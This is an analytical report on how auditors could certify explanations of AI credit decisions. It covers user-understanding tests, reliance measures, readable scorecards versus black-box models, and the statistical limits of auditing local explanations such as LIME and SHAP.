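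People given a perfectly placed heat map were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 62.5 per cent when the heat map overlapped the true spot by 85 per cent, 54.4 per cent at 70 per cent overlap, and 52.5 per cent at 55 per cent overlap. The drop between perfect placement and 70 per cent overlap was large, at 0.76 standard deviations, while the result for 85 per cent overlap was inconclusive. Even with perfectly placed heat maps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right.

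Inaccurate explanations therefore prevented understanding, but accurate ones did not guarantee it. The task was artificial and every participant had a heat map, so the study can't show how much an accurate explanation helps. It does show that testing an explanation's fidelity and testing readers' understanding can catch different failures.

### Four kinds of test

The curve task is an example of forward simulation, in which people predict a system's output on new cases. For the bank, an auditor could show applicants several decisions with their letters, then ask which of two other applicants the model would rate as riskier. People can predict correctly without being able to say what the prediction depends on. Of the 23 people who were shown perfect heat maps and predicted accurately, only 12 correctly described what the AI was looking for.

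An auditor can also plant errors, such as another customer's missed payments, and ask readers to find them. The test also needs cases without errors, because otherwise a reader could get full marks by calling every decision wrong.

The most useful test for a refused applicant is probably the one in the checklist, in which she chooses the change that would lower her estimated risk most. The auditor has to check her answer by rerunning the model, because checking it against the letter would let a clear but false letter pass.

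The fourth test concerns reliance, and it suits loan officers who can overrule the model. An officer decides a case alone, sees the model's recommendation and decides again. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses two rates for this:

reliance on good advice = switches to right advice / cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right

resistance to bad advice = refusals to switch / cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong

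Overall accuracy can stay the same even when explanations change how often people accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. Suppose officers disagree with a model in 100 cases, and the model is right in 60 of them. Without explanations, the officers switch to the model's answer in 42 of those 60 cases and keep their own in 28 of the other 40, so they end up right 70 times. With explanations, they switch in 48 of the 60 and keep their own answer in 22 of the 40. They are still right 70 times, but they now accept 18 wrong recommendations instead of 12.

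### Early experiments on people and models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that designers cannot build interpretability into a model directly. Designers can control things like the number of inputs, but only people's behaviour shows whether those choices helped. The researchers ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. The model used either two or eight inputs, but its predictions were practically the same for everyone.

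In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were much better at predicting the model's output. The test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment in an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.3 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants. The researchers suspected that the details of the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In their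 fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference practically disappeared.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a study of how well people and AI decide together, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations, the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one of those studies, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the AI and 75 per cent for the two together. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often raises their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

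Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for people who also saw which words had led to the answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

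### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

These results make it necessary to sort newer studies by what they measured, since an explanation can improve understanding without improving reliance or decisions.

The experiment on understanding that is most relevant to the loan letters is from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders. For *Credit where credit is due* (2025), researchers asked consumers online to judge credit decisions. Some decisions rested on incorrect data and others on a flaw in the algorithm's logic. The FCA found that the type of explanation significantly affected people's judgements, but the effect depended on the type of error. According to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance association AFIA, listing the data the algorithm used made incorrect data harder to spot but helped people challenge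 flawed logic. An audit that tested a letter with only one kind of error could therefore misjudge the letter.

The results on reliance are mixed. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two studies in which 242 participants approved loans or screened job applicants with an AI's advice. Some participants saw which inputs lay behind each recommendation, and others saw rules or a general summary of the model. When the AI was right and confident, participants' estimated accuracy, based on the published coefficients, was about 81 per cent for those who saw the inputs and 73 per cent for the others.

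When the AI was wrong and unsure, the inputs seemed to protect people who dislike effortful thinking and mislead people who enjoy it. This finding is fragile because it rests on only 133 decisions. According to the text, people copied the AI's mistakes in 11 to 28 per cent of cases, but the coefficients imply roughly 60 to 80 per cent for the hiring task.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports a more encouraging result from two experiments in which domain experts could delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best form of support depended on the task in three studies with visual and logical puzzles.

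*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether explanations improve decisions. It combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People with AI advice and explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations, but they outperformed people with the advice alone by only 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 would be less than one point. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain over advice alone was 0.05, which chance could explain, and in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output, so these figures don't show whether explanations improve understanding.

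*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Gains over unaided people were larger where the AI gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Haag's comparison is more informative here because it holds the AI advice constant.

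Decision quality is therefore a poor pass criterion for explainability. An auditor would need about 1,900 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.09. A bank could also improve its decisions by buying a more accurate model, without changing its letters.

### Why ratings are weak evidence

Asking applicants whether they found the letter clear would be much cheaper than testing them, but their answers may not show whether they understood it. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59 per cent of people shown perfect heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37 per cent of those shown the least accurate heat maps, although that group predicted barely better than chance. On average, no rating correlated above 0.24 with people's actual performance. The link was stronger with perfect heat maps and mostly vanished with imperfect ones, so ratings were least informative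 about the explanations an auditor most needs to catch.

Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap between how useful explanations seemed and how much they improved accuracy. On the law questions, 63 per cent of people found the AI's help useful when it came with expert-written explanations, which argued for a second answer when the AI was unsure, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate. In the British credit experiment, people welcomed the extra information and felt more able to disagree with the algorithm, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025). However, some of that information made errors harder to find.

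Trust is no better as a substitute for understanding, because an applicant may trust a rejection letter that hides the real reason well. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. Researchers still measure trust far more often than reliance. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and two that measured reliance.

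### A user test for the loan letters

The bank's explanations have two audiences with different tasks, so the auditor needs two tests. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| | Refused applicants | Loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200, drawn at random from recent refusals | 70 who can overrule the model |
| Main task | Choose which of five changes would lower the estimated risk most | Decide 24 old applications, 8 of them with planted errors |
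| Comparison group | A refusal letter that lists the data used but gives no reasons | The model's score and recommendation without reasons |
| Pass rule | A clear improvement over the comparison group, and at least 80 of 100 right about their own letters | No material rise in following faulty recommendations, and at least 80 per cent right on the five-changes question |

The checklist used the five-changes question without a comparison group. Some applicants would answer it correctly from common sense alone, since most people know that banks dislike debt, and the comparison group shows how much the letter adds to that.

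Withholding reasons from real applicants would be unfair and in some countries unlawful, so all 200 participants start with an anonymised case about someone else. The auditor randomly assigns half of them to read the bank's letter and the other half to read the version without reasons. The 100 who saw the bank's letter then answer the same question about their own refusals.

In some cases the main reason for the decision should be surprising, such as the applicant's postcode. One of the five changes should therefore be the same application from a different postcode. An applicant can't easily act on that, but including it can help auditors notice if the bank has removed postcode from its letters, because readers will then tend to choose debt and get the answer wrong.

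Participants also check two files for incorrect data, only one of which contains any, and explain a refusal in their own words. The auditor reports these results but names the five-changes question in advance as the main outcome, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards.

The number of applicants depends on the improvement that the auditor wants to detect. If p₁ is the share of correct answers without reasons and p₂ the share with them, each group needs about

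n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. To detect a rise from 60 to 80 per cent, the auditor needs 79 people per group, so 100 leaves room for dropouts. A rise from 60 to 70 per cent would take 353 per group. Easy questions can require even larger groups. In the FCA's pre-test, 87.5 per cent of judgements were correct, and detecting a rise from there to 92.5 per cent would take about 560 per group.

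The improvement counts as clear if its 95 per cent confidence interval lies above zero. If 82 of 100 people answer correctly with reasons and 60 of 100 without, the interval runs from about 10 to 34 points and the bank passes this part. If 72 of 100 answer correctly without reasons, the interval includes zero and the bank fails. On the second part, a bank whose letters work for 85 per cent of applicants has about a 93 per cent chance of reaching 80 out of 100, while a bank whose letters work for 70 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance.

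A test of loan officers needs planted errors because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Each officer first decides without seeing the model's score. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people gave their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. But the officers' test should follow the bank's real procedure. If officers normally see the score first, a test that makes them decide beforehand will make the explanations look more helpful than they are in practice.

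The officers' pass rule has to require evidence that explanations do no material harm, and failing to find harm in a small sample is not enough. Baer and colleagues handled a similar problem with a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a margin fixed in advance. Here the margin is a rise of 15 points in the share of faulty recommendations that officers follow.

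If that share is 30 per cent with or without reasons, the auditor needs 116 independent decisions per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out such a rise, with a 5 per cent risk of wrongly doing so. Eight decisions by one officer are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.2, they count as about 3.3 independent decisions, so each group needs 35 officers. A smaller bank could run the test jointly with other lenders that use the same system. Officers also have to answer the five-changes question, because an explanation they ignored would not cause a rise either.

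### Cost, varied readers and artificial tasks

A bank may think these tests cost too much to repeat for every certificate, but an auditor can reuse the questions, the comparison letter and the scoring program for other lenders and replace only the cases. Much of the researchers' time goes into writing and piloting the questions, and their time costs more than the payments to participants. Baer and colleagues paid participants £3 each, or £600 in total, for a task with a median time of 12 minutes. Refused applicants are harder to recruit, but paying the same number of them £30 each would cost £6,000.

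Medicine regulation shows that routine user tests are feasible. The European Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* (2009) covers the leaflets in medicine boxes. *Making leaflets clearer* quotes the official pass rule, which requires that 90 per cent of participants can find the information and 90 per cent of those can show that they understand it, or 16 people out of 20. Norway's medicines regulator, DMP, also expects participants to answer in their own words and act appropriately in an imagined situation (*Readability testing and bridging*).

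A test with 20 people costs little but is imprecise. If only 70 per cent of all readers could use a leaflet, at least 16 of the 20 would still succeed in about 24 tests out of 100. Tests should therefore be more thorough when the risk is higher. Twenty interviews may be enough for a decision about a small credit-card limit, but refusing someone a mortgage justifies the full comparison.

Testing explanations on AI models instead of people would be cheaper. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tried this by giving models tasks from earlier human experiments. On one text-classification task, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their accuracy, which did not match the human setting. Models could help an auditor find badly worded questions, but the auditor would still need to test applicants before certifying what they understand.

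Differences between readers are a harder problem. Of 100 applicants, 80 might read English fluently. If 72 of them answer correctly but only 8 of the other 20 do, the bank would pass with exactly 80 correct answers, even though its letters fail most of the less fluent readers. Cau and Spano's results are too weak to show which groups need which explanation, but they are a reason to look for gaps between groups.

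The auditor should recruit extra people from groups likely to struggle and set a minimum for each. Twenty people are too few for this, because a result of 80 per cent could easily be off by 17 or 18 points either way. Where a refusal can do serious harm, each group needs a sample of its own.

Laboratory tasks also differ from real refusals. Baer and colleagues' participants all had university degrees and nothing at stake in the curves. Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants. A refused applicant may be upset and skim the letter, or she may study it with a friend who works in a bank. An experiment could therefore overstate or understate how well she will understand the letter.

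Following up real cases can correct some of this. The auditor can check complaints that the bank upheld and ask whether the letter gave the applicant enough information to find the error herself. When people apply again, the auditor can see whether they made the change the letter pointed to and whether it lowered their estimated risk. The number of complaints is a poor measure on its own, because applicants who understood the letter and those who gave up both stay silent. So the auditor should also phone a random sample of people who never complained and ask what they think they would have to change.

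## The view that explanations are the wrong thing to certify

Process audits, fidelity measures and user tests all assume that a bank uses a model nobody can understand and then explains it. Some critics want the bank to replace the model with one that people can understand. Others would let the bank keep its model but have the auditor test the decisions instead of the letters explaining them.

### Reading the model instead of an explanation

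The best-known case for readable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018). Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should not use a black box, meaning a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, when a readable one would work as well.

Rudin's main objection is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a reader can't tell which group her case falls into. Even matching every prediction would not be enough, because the explanation could use different inputs from the model. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will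 be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may not have used race.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. LIME's formula is an approximation, but the statement "with an average postcode, you would have been accepted" can be exactly true of a model without reproducing it. The statement is merely incomplete, and Rudin objects separately that incomplete explanations may leave out too much to make sense.

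She also points out that people often know things that are not in the data. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and many judges may be unaware of this. A loan officer might learn that an applicant missed two payments while in hospital. With a readable model, the officer can see how much those payments counted and discount them.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Banks usually defend black boxes as more accurate. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. On records from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as the proprietary tool COMPAS. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one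 of them won a prize.

Her suggested reason is that many different models usually fit finite data about equally well. These models are together called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular bank.

Much of the later evidence concerns the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a sum of separate contributions from the inputs that people can plot and inspect. Unlike SHAP values, these contributions are what the model adds up to make its prediction. The studies below mostly report the AUC, which for a loan model is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

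In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBMs averaged 0.919 on 40 datasets, and the popular black boxes XGBoost and LightGBM averaged 0.917. The EBMs' lead came from 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, the published averages imply that all three models were within about 0.001 of each other. Two smaller readable models scored 0.006 to 0.014 lower than these three. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested models on 88,413 people and found an AUC of 0.843 for an EBM and 0.844 for the best black box.

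Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of black box. They learn from huge numbers of synthetic tables and can then make predictions on a new table without further training. Tuned neural networks and boosted trees led the first ranking of a public benchmark, published in *TabArena* (2025). *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, foundation models held all of the top ten places among the 99 methods ranked on that benchmark.

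The ranking uses Elo scores, as in chess. The gap between two scores gives the expected share of wins, with a standard random forest fixed at 1,000 (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). The table covers the 38 datasets for classification, the kind of task closest to predicting default. The last column shows the average reduction in error from switching from the listed method to the best method on each dataset.

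| Method | Readable? | Elo | Expected wins against the tuned EBM | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2, a foundation model | No | 1,929 | 98% | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 1,340 | 60% | 20% |
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 1,268 | – | 23% |
| XGBoost, default settings | No | 1,225 | 44% | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 1,027 | 20% | 33% |

Rudin's claim therefore holds up well against the black boxes of 2018, but on this benchmark the best current models are clearly more accurate. Whether a lender would gain as much is uncertain, because only two of the benchmark's 51 datasets have more than 100,000 rows, and large banks have far more customers than that. The heart study found almost no gain from foundation models, but it tested older ones that now rank well below the leaders.

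The bank therefore has to run the comparison on its own data. Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would forbid a black box when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would make the organisation report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A certifier could adopt either, but would have to define "equally well" in advance. The heart study used a margin of 0.005 in AUC, which for the bank would mean misranking at most 5 more of every 1,000 pairs of customers.

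The bank should also have to try several kinds of readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a bank that tried only one could easily pick a poor one and declare that readable models perform too poorly. The paper also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train, but the extra time is modest for a model that will decide thousands of loans.

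### What remains to check in a scorecard

Suppose the bank replaces its model with this illustrative scorecard and refuses anyone with 6 points or more.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Postcode in group D | 4 |
| Two or more missed payments in the past year | 2 |
| Debt above 40 per cent of annual income | 1 |
| Credit history shorter than two years | 1 |
| Less than a year in the current job | 1 |

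The applicant is refused a loan because she gets 4 points for her postcode, 2 for missed payments and 1 for debt. She can see that paying off the debt would leave her with 6 points and another refusal, while a year without missed payments would bring her down to 5 and get her the loan. The auditor can see without SHAP that her postcode is the main reason for the refusal, but still has three things to check.

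The inputs have to be meaningful. She can't interpret "Group D" unless the bank explains how it grouped the postcodes. If another machine-learning model did the grouping, the scorecard still contains a black box. The same would be true of a line that gave 4 points for a low score bought from a credit bureau. The auditor should trace each input back to facts that an applicant could recognise and correct, and check whether the input is a proxy for a protected attribute.

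The model also has to be short enough to follow. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. She also describes longer models that give short reasons. A lender could have hundreds of rules, refuse anyone who meets at least one, and show each refused applicant only one of the rules they met. The reason would be accurate, but an applicant who met three rules could fix the problem they were shown and be refused again. The lender should therefore list every rule the applicant met. The auditor can test whether the model is short enough by giving people the scorecard and ten applications and counting how many decisions they work out correctly.

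Finally, the software has to do what the scorecard describes. The auditor can recalculate a few hundred decisions by hand, including edge cases such as a debt of exactly 40 per cent or an empty employment field. A separate fraud filter might refuse some people before the scorecard is used. Typing errors also matter, and longer forms are more likely to contain them. Rudin notes that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1 entry in 100, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 18 per cent of forms with 20 entries and 5 per cent of those with five.

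User tests are still necessary when a model is readable. In experiments on predicting apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting one of its obvious mistakes than people who could not.

### When the bank and the applicant want different things

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) object to explanations for a different reason. When engineers debug their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation against it.

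1. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. An explanation serves these purposes only if it is true.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Software can measure how the score changes when the inputs change, but there are many ways to do so, and none is uniquely correct.
3. The bank therefore has a choice of plausible explanations. It can choose the explanation method, the settings, the reference group and even the model, and it can pick whatever suits it without falsifying anything.
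4. An examiner who wants to check that an explanation fits the model must at least be able to submit cases and see the results. But with that access she can test the decisions directly, so she no longer needs the bank's explanations.

The experiments mainly support the third step. For each person in a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 changes that would have reversed the model's decision. For a typical person, fewer than half of the changes that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. In a constructed example with two groups of people, changing the reference group moved almost all the importance from one input to another.

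At the bank, an auditor could test the model directly by rerunning it on 2,000 old applications with only the postcode changed. If 120 decisions change, postcode matters in 6 per cent of cases, regardless of the reasons given in the letters. The auditor could also compare acceptance rates for men and women. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can establish from queries alone.

The third step is convincing when the bank sets its own criteria, but less so when a certifier fixes the method and the reference group. The bank could still choose a model whose reasons look better, but the letter would then have to describe the model that refused the applicant. Although there is no single correct explanation, some explanations are still unacceptable. A letter that omits postcode when postcode decided the case is misleading under any reasonable definition.

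The fourth step does not account for what the applicant needs. She cannot tell from a result of 6 per cent whether she is one of the 120. The auditor could find out by changing the postcode in her file, but that finding would itself be an explanation. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, and say that what matters is who designs them. Their argument is therefore a good reason to take control of the explanation away from the bank, but not to leave the applicant without one.

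The possibility that many models fit the data equally well also complicates Rudin's proposal. A bank could then choose among readable models too, and might prefer a scorecard that replaces postcode with something less conspicuous. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this.

### What certification specialists expect

People who work on certification are less dismissive of explanations, although they doubt that explanations alone would be enough for a certificate. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI (XAI), certification or both between January and March 2024. All came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers found them through their own networks. Six had the highest rating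 for certification expertise and five had it for AI expertise, but only one had it for both.

The experts had used explanations to find errors and biases, check whether a model was plausible during development, and discuss it with colleagues in other fields. One had found a bias in a text model, and another had found errors in an image model. Explanations for users often failed because they were too complex or because the experts meant to read them had no time. One expert reported trouble with explanations that tell people what to change, because too many inputs were sensitive or impossible to change.

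Their doubts about certification were mostly about evidence. Almost all thought that explainability could not really be measured, or at least not without user studies. Some explanation methods also give unstable results or conflict with each other. Two experts pointed out that certifiers traditionally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume the evidence itself is correct. An explanation can be wrong even when the manufacturer is honest, so certifiers would need to know how the software produced it.

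Some experts thought that explanations would have little influence because certification would depend on performance thresholds and other requirements. Others wanted to include explanations as one piece of evidence among several, since anything that reveals defects makes a system safer. In the summary table, eight of the 15 experts expected explanations to have a medium impact on certification, three low, three low to medium, and one medium to high.

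They preferred alternatives such as formal verification, which proves that a model has a certain property. For the bank, this could mean proving that a higher income never raises the estimated risk if everything else stays the same. They also mentioned estimates of the model's uncertainty and, wherever possible, simple models that people can read. In *AI Certification*, a later summary, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber conclude that certifiers will rely mainly on examining how developers build their systems.

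The sample is small and comes from one region, and the experts mostly discussed whether explanations can show that a system is safe. Certifying that a system is explainable is a narrower claim. The bank's letters could show applicants exactly why it refused them without proving that the model is safe to use.

### Certifying on performance and explanation together

*Explainable AI* (January 2026) contrasts "trust by performance" with "trust by understanding" and argues for using both kinds of evidence. Performance tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to test, and can leave it unclear who is responsible for a failure. Explanations can reveal that a model relies on a coincidence. Rudin gives the example of a neural network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable", which marked the type of X-ray machine. She accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would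 have exposed this.

*Explainable AI* proposes that certifiers compare explanations with known physical laws, watch how they change under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. The paper does not test whether these checks help certifiers catch more faults. Its main examples come from engineering, where a model that violates the conservation of energy is plainly wrong. Lending has no such laws, although an auditor would rightly be suspicious if more missed payments lowered the estimated risk. Inconsistent explanations also may not mean that the model is uncertain, because the explanation software can cause them too.

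*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends black boxes with explanations more directly. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable additive model. Predictors built from the explanations lost little of the black box's performance, so an organisation could keep the extra accuracy and still learn most of what a readable model would show. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to know how the model behaves in general, but it does not establish that the reasons in one applicant's letter are correct. Rudin made the same objection to explanations that are right 90 per cent of the time.

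A certifier who wants both kinds of evidence should require the bank to pass each separately, since an average could hide a failure, as it can in a checklist. Suppose the bank's model is accurate and treats men and women alike, but the applicant's file contains another customer's missed payments. A performance test will not reveal the mistake, since one wrong file among thousands barely changes the result. The applicant knows that she paid on time, but she can only ask the bank to correct the file if she learns from the letter that missed payments counted against her.

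## Whether an outside auditor can verify an explanation

The applicant can get her file corrected only if the letter reports what really counted against her. If the bank could invent reasons without anyone noticing, its certificate would be worth very little. The four views differ over how serious this danger is. A process auditor works largely from records the bank wrote. To measure fidelity or mark applicants' answers to the five-changes question, an auditor has to rerun the model and so needs access to it. Critics such as Bordt and colleagues expect the bank to prefer reasons that suit it. This worry is realistic, because researchers have shown that providers can manipulate common explanation tools.

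### Checking letters without the model

Suppose a consumer group collects decision letters from thousands of the bank's applicants. It knows what each person entered on the form, what the bank decided and what explanation it gave, but it cannot run the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many such cases an auditor needs to tell whether the explanations are accurate.

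In their framework, a local explanation consists of a region R around the applicant and a simple rule g that should predict the model's decisions inside it. The bank might explain that it refuses people whose debt exceeds 40 per cent of their income and who have missed at least two payments. R then contains everyone who fits that description, and g predicts refusal for all of them. The Anchors method produces explanations of this kind. LIME roughly fits the framework too, with its weighted sum as the rule and the applicant's neighbourhood as the region.

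The local loss measures how often the rule is wrong:

local loss = share of applicants in R for whom g and the model f give different decisions

If 200 applicants fit the description and the bank accepted 14 of them, the local loss is 7 per cent. The auditor also sets a threshold γ, say 10 per cent, and calculates

explainability loss = share of all explanations whose local loss is γ or more

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this share to an average. An average loss of 5 per cent could mean that every explanation is wrong 5 per cent of the time, or that one in ten is wrong half the time and the rest are always right.

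The last quantity is the locality λ, the smallest share of applicants that any explanation's region contains. A rule for a region containing only the applicant would be perfectly accurate but useless, while a rule for a region containing everyone would have to be as complicated as the model.

### How many cases the auditor needs

The auditor has to estimate the explainability loss from n random cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg allow two tolerances. The first, ε₁, lets the threshold shift slightly, and the second, ε₂, allows an error in the estimated share. If ε is the larger of the two, the auditor may fail when

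n ≤ c₀ / ( ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. With so few cases, there is always some model and some set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least one time in three. In plain words, the necessary sample grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, so regions half as large require nearly twice as many cases.

The theorem assumes that both tolerances are below 1/48, γ is below 1/3 and λ is below ε₂². It also assumes that at least one input, such as exact income, varies so finely that no two applicants share a value. It covers yes-or-no decisions and describes the worst case, so a particular bank may be easier to audit.

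Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditing method that works. It splits the cases into two parts and uses one to check the explanations in the other. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it needs at most

n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

This bound applies to any model and any explanations with locality λ. Suppose γ is 10 per cent and the auditor accepts loose tolerances of 0.5 for ε₁ and 0.05 for ε₂. The formula gives about 10,400 cases if every region contains at least 4 per cent of applicants, and about 400 million if the smallest region contains one applicant in a million.

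λ is important in both bounds, but their numerical values are far apart. With the constants from the proof and tolerances of 0.01, a locality of one in a million rules out only samples of about 13,000 or fewer. The theorems therefore show how the difficulty grows, and an auditor who wants a sample size for a real bank has to calculate it from the regions.

### One applicant in a million

Regions can shrink very quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the bank's 20 inputs are independent and a region covers half the probability in each, for example all incomes above the median. A random applicant falls inside it with probability

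(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

which is about one in a million. An auditor would need roughly a million random cases to expect one more inside the region. A bank that decides 50,000 applications a year would take 21 years to supply them. One case would also prove little. Estimating a local loss of about 10 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes around 140 cases in the region, or some 145 million applications.

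The result depends on how the bank draws its regions. A region that covers 90 per cent of the probability in each of the 20 inputs holds 12 per cent of applicants. A rule that uses only three inputs and covers half of the probability in each holds one applicant in eight, however many other inputs the model uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check Anchors explanations for tables with few inputs. A certifier could therefore require every explanation to come with a region that holds at least, say, 1 per cent of applicants.

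"Auditing Local Explanations is Hard" gives a more pessimistic result for explanations whose rule is a weighted sum. In its example, the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For any case on the outer sphere, a weighted-sum explanation with a ball-shaped region either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one in a billion. The paper argues that LIME's regions are probably tiny for photographs too, based on how closely published explanations fit individual images, but it does not measure them.

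Even when regions are tiny, pooling cases can show how accurate the explanations are on average. Among 10,000 random applicants in the 20-input example, there would be about 95 cases of one applicant falling inside another's region. If the rule were wrong in 45 of those cases, the consumer group would know that the explanations were poor on average. But it would rarely see more than one other person in the same region, so it could not tell whether about half the explanations were worthless or all of them were wrong about half the time. It also could not tell any one applicant whether her own letter was accurate.

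### Two limits of the theorems

SHAP, the method the bank uses, falls outside the framework because it divides up one applicant's score without giving a region or a rule that covers other applicants. It is no easier to check for that reason. A single accepted applicant is evidence against a rule that the bank refuses everyone in that applicant's region, but nobody else's decision directly contradicts the statement that postcode added 8 percentage points to this applicant's risk.

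Passing the test is also necessary but not sufficient for trusting the explanations, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress. Suppose 95 per cent of applicants with high debts and two missed payments live in postcodes that the model penalises, and the bank refuses them for that reason. The rule about debts and missed payments then has a local loss of about 5 per cent and passes, although the letter doesn't mention the postcode that led to the refusals. An auditor would have to change the postcode and rerun the model to find this out.

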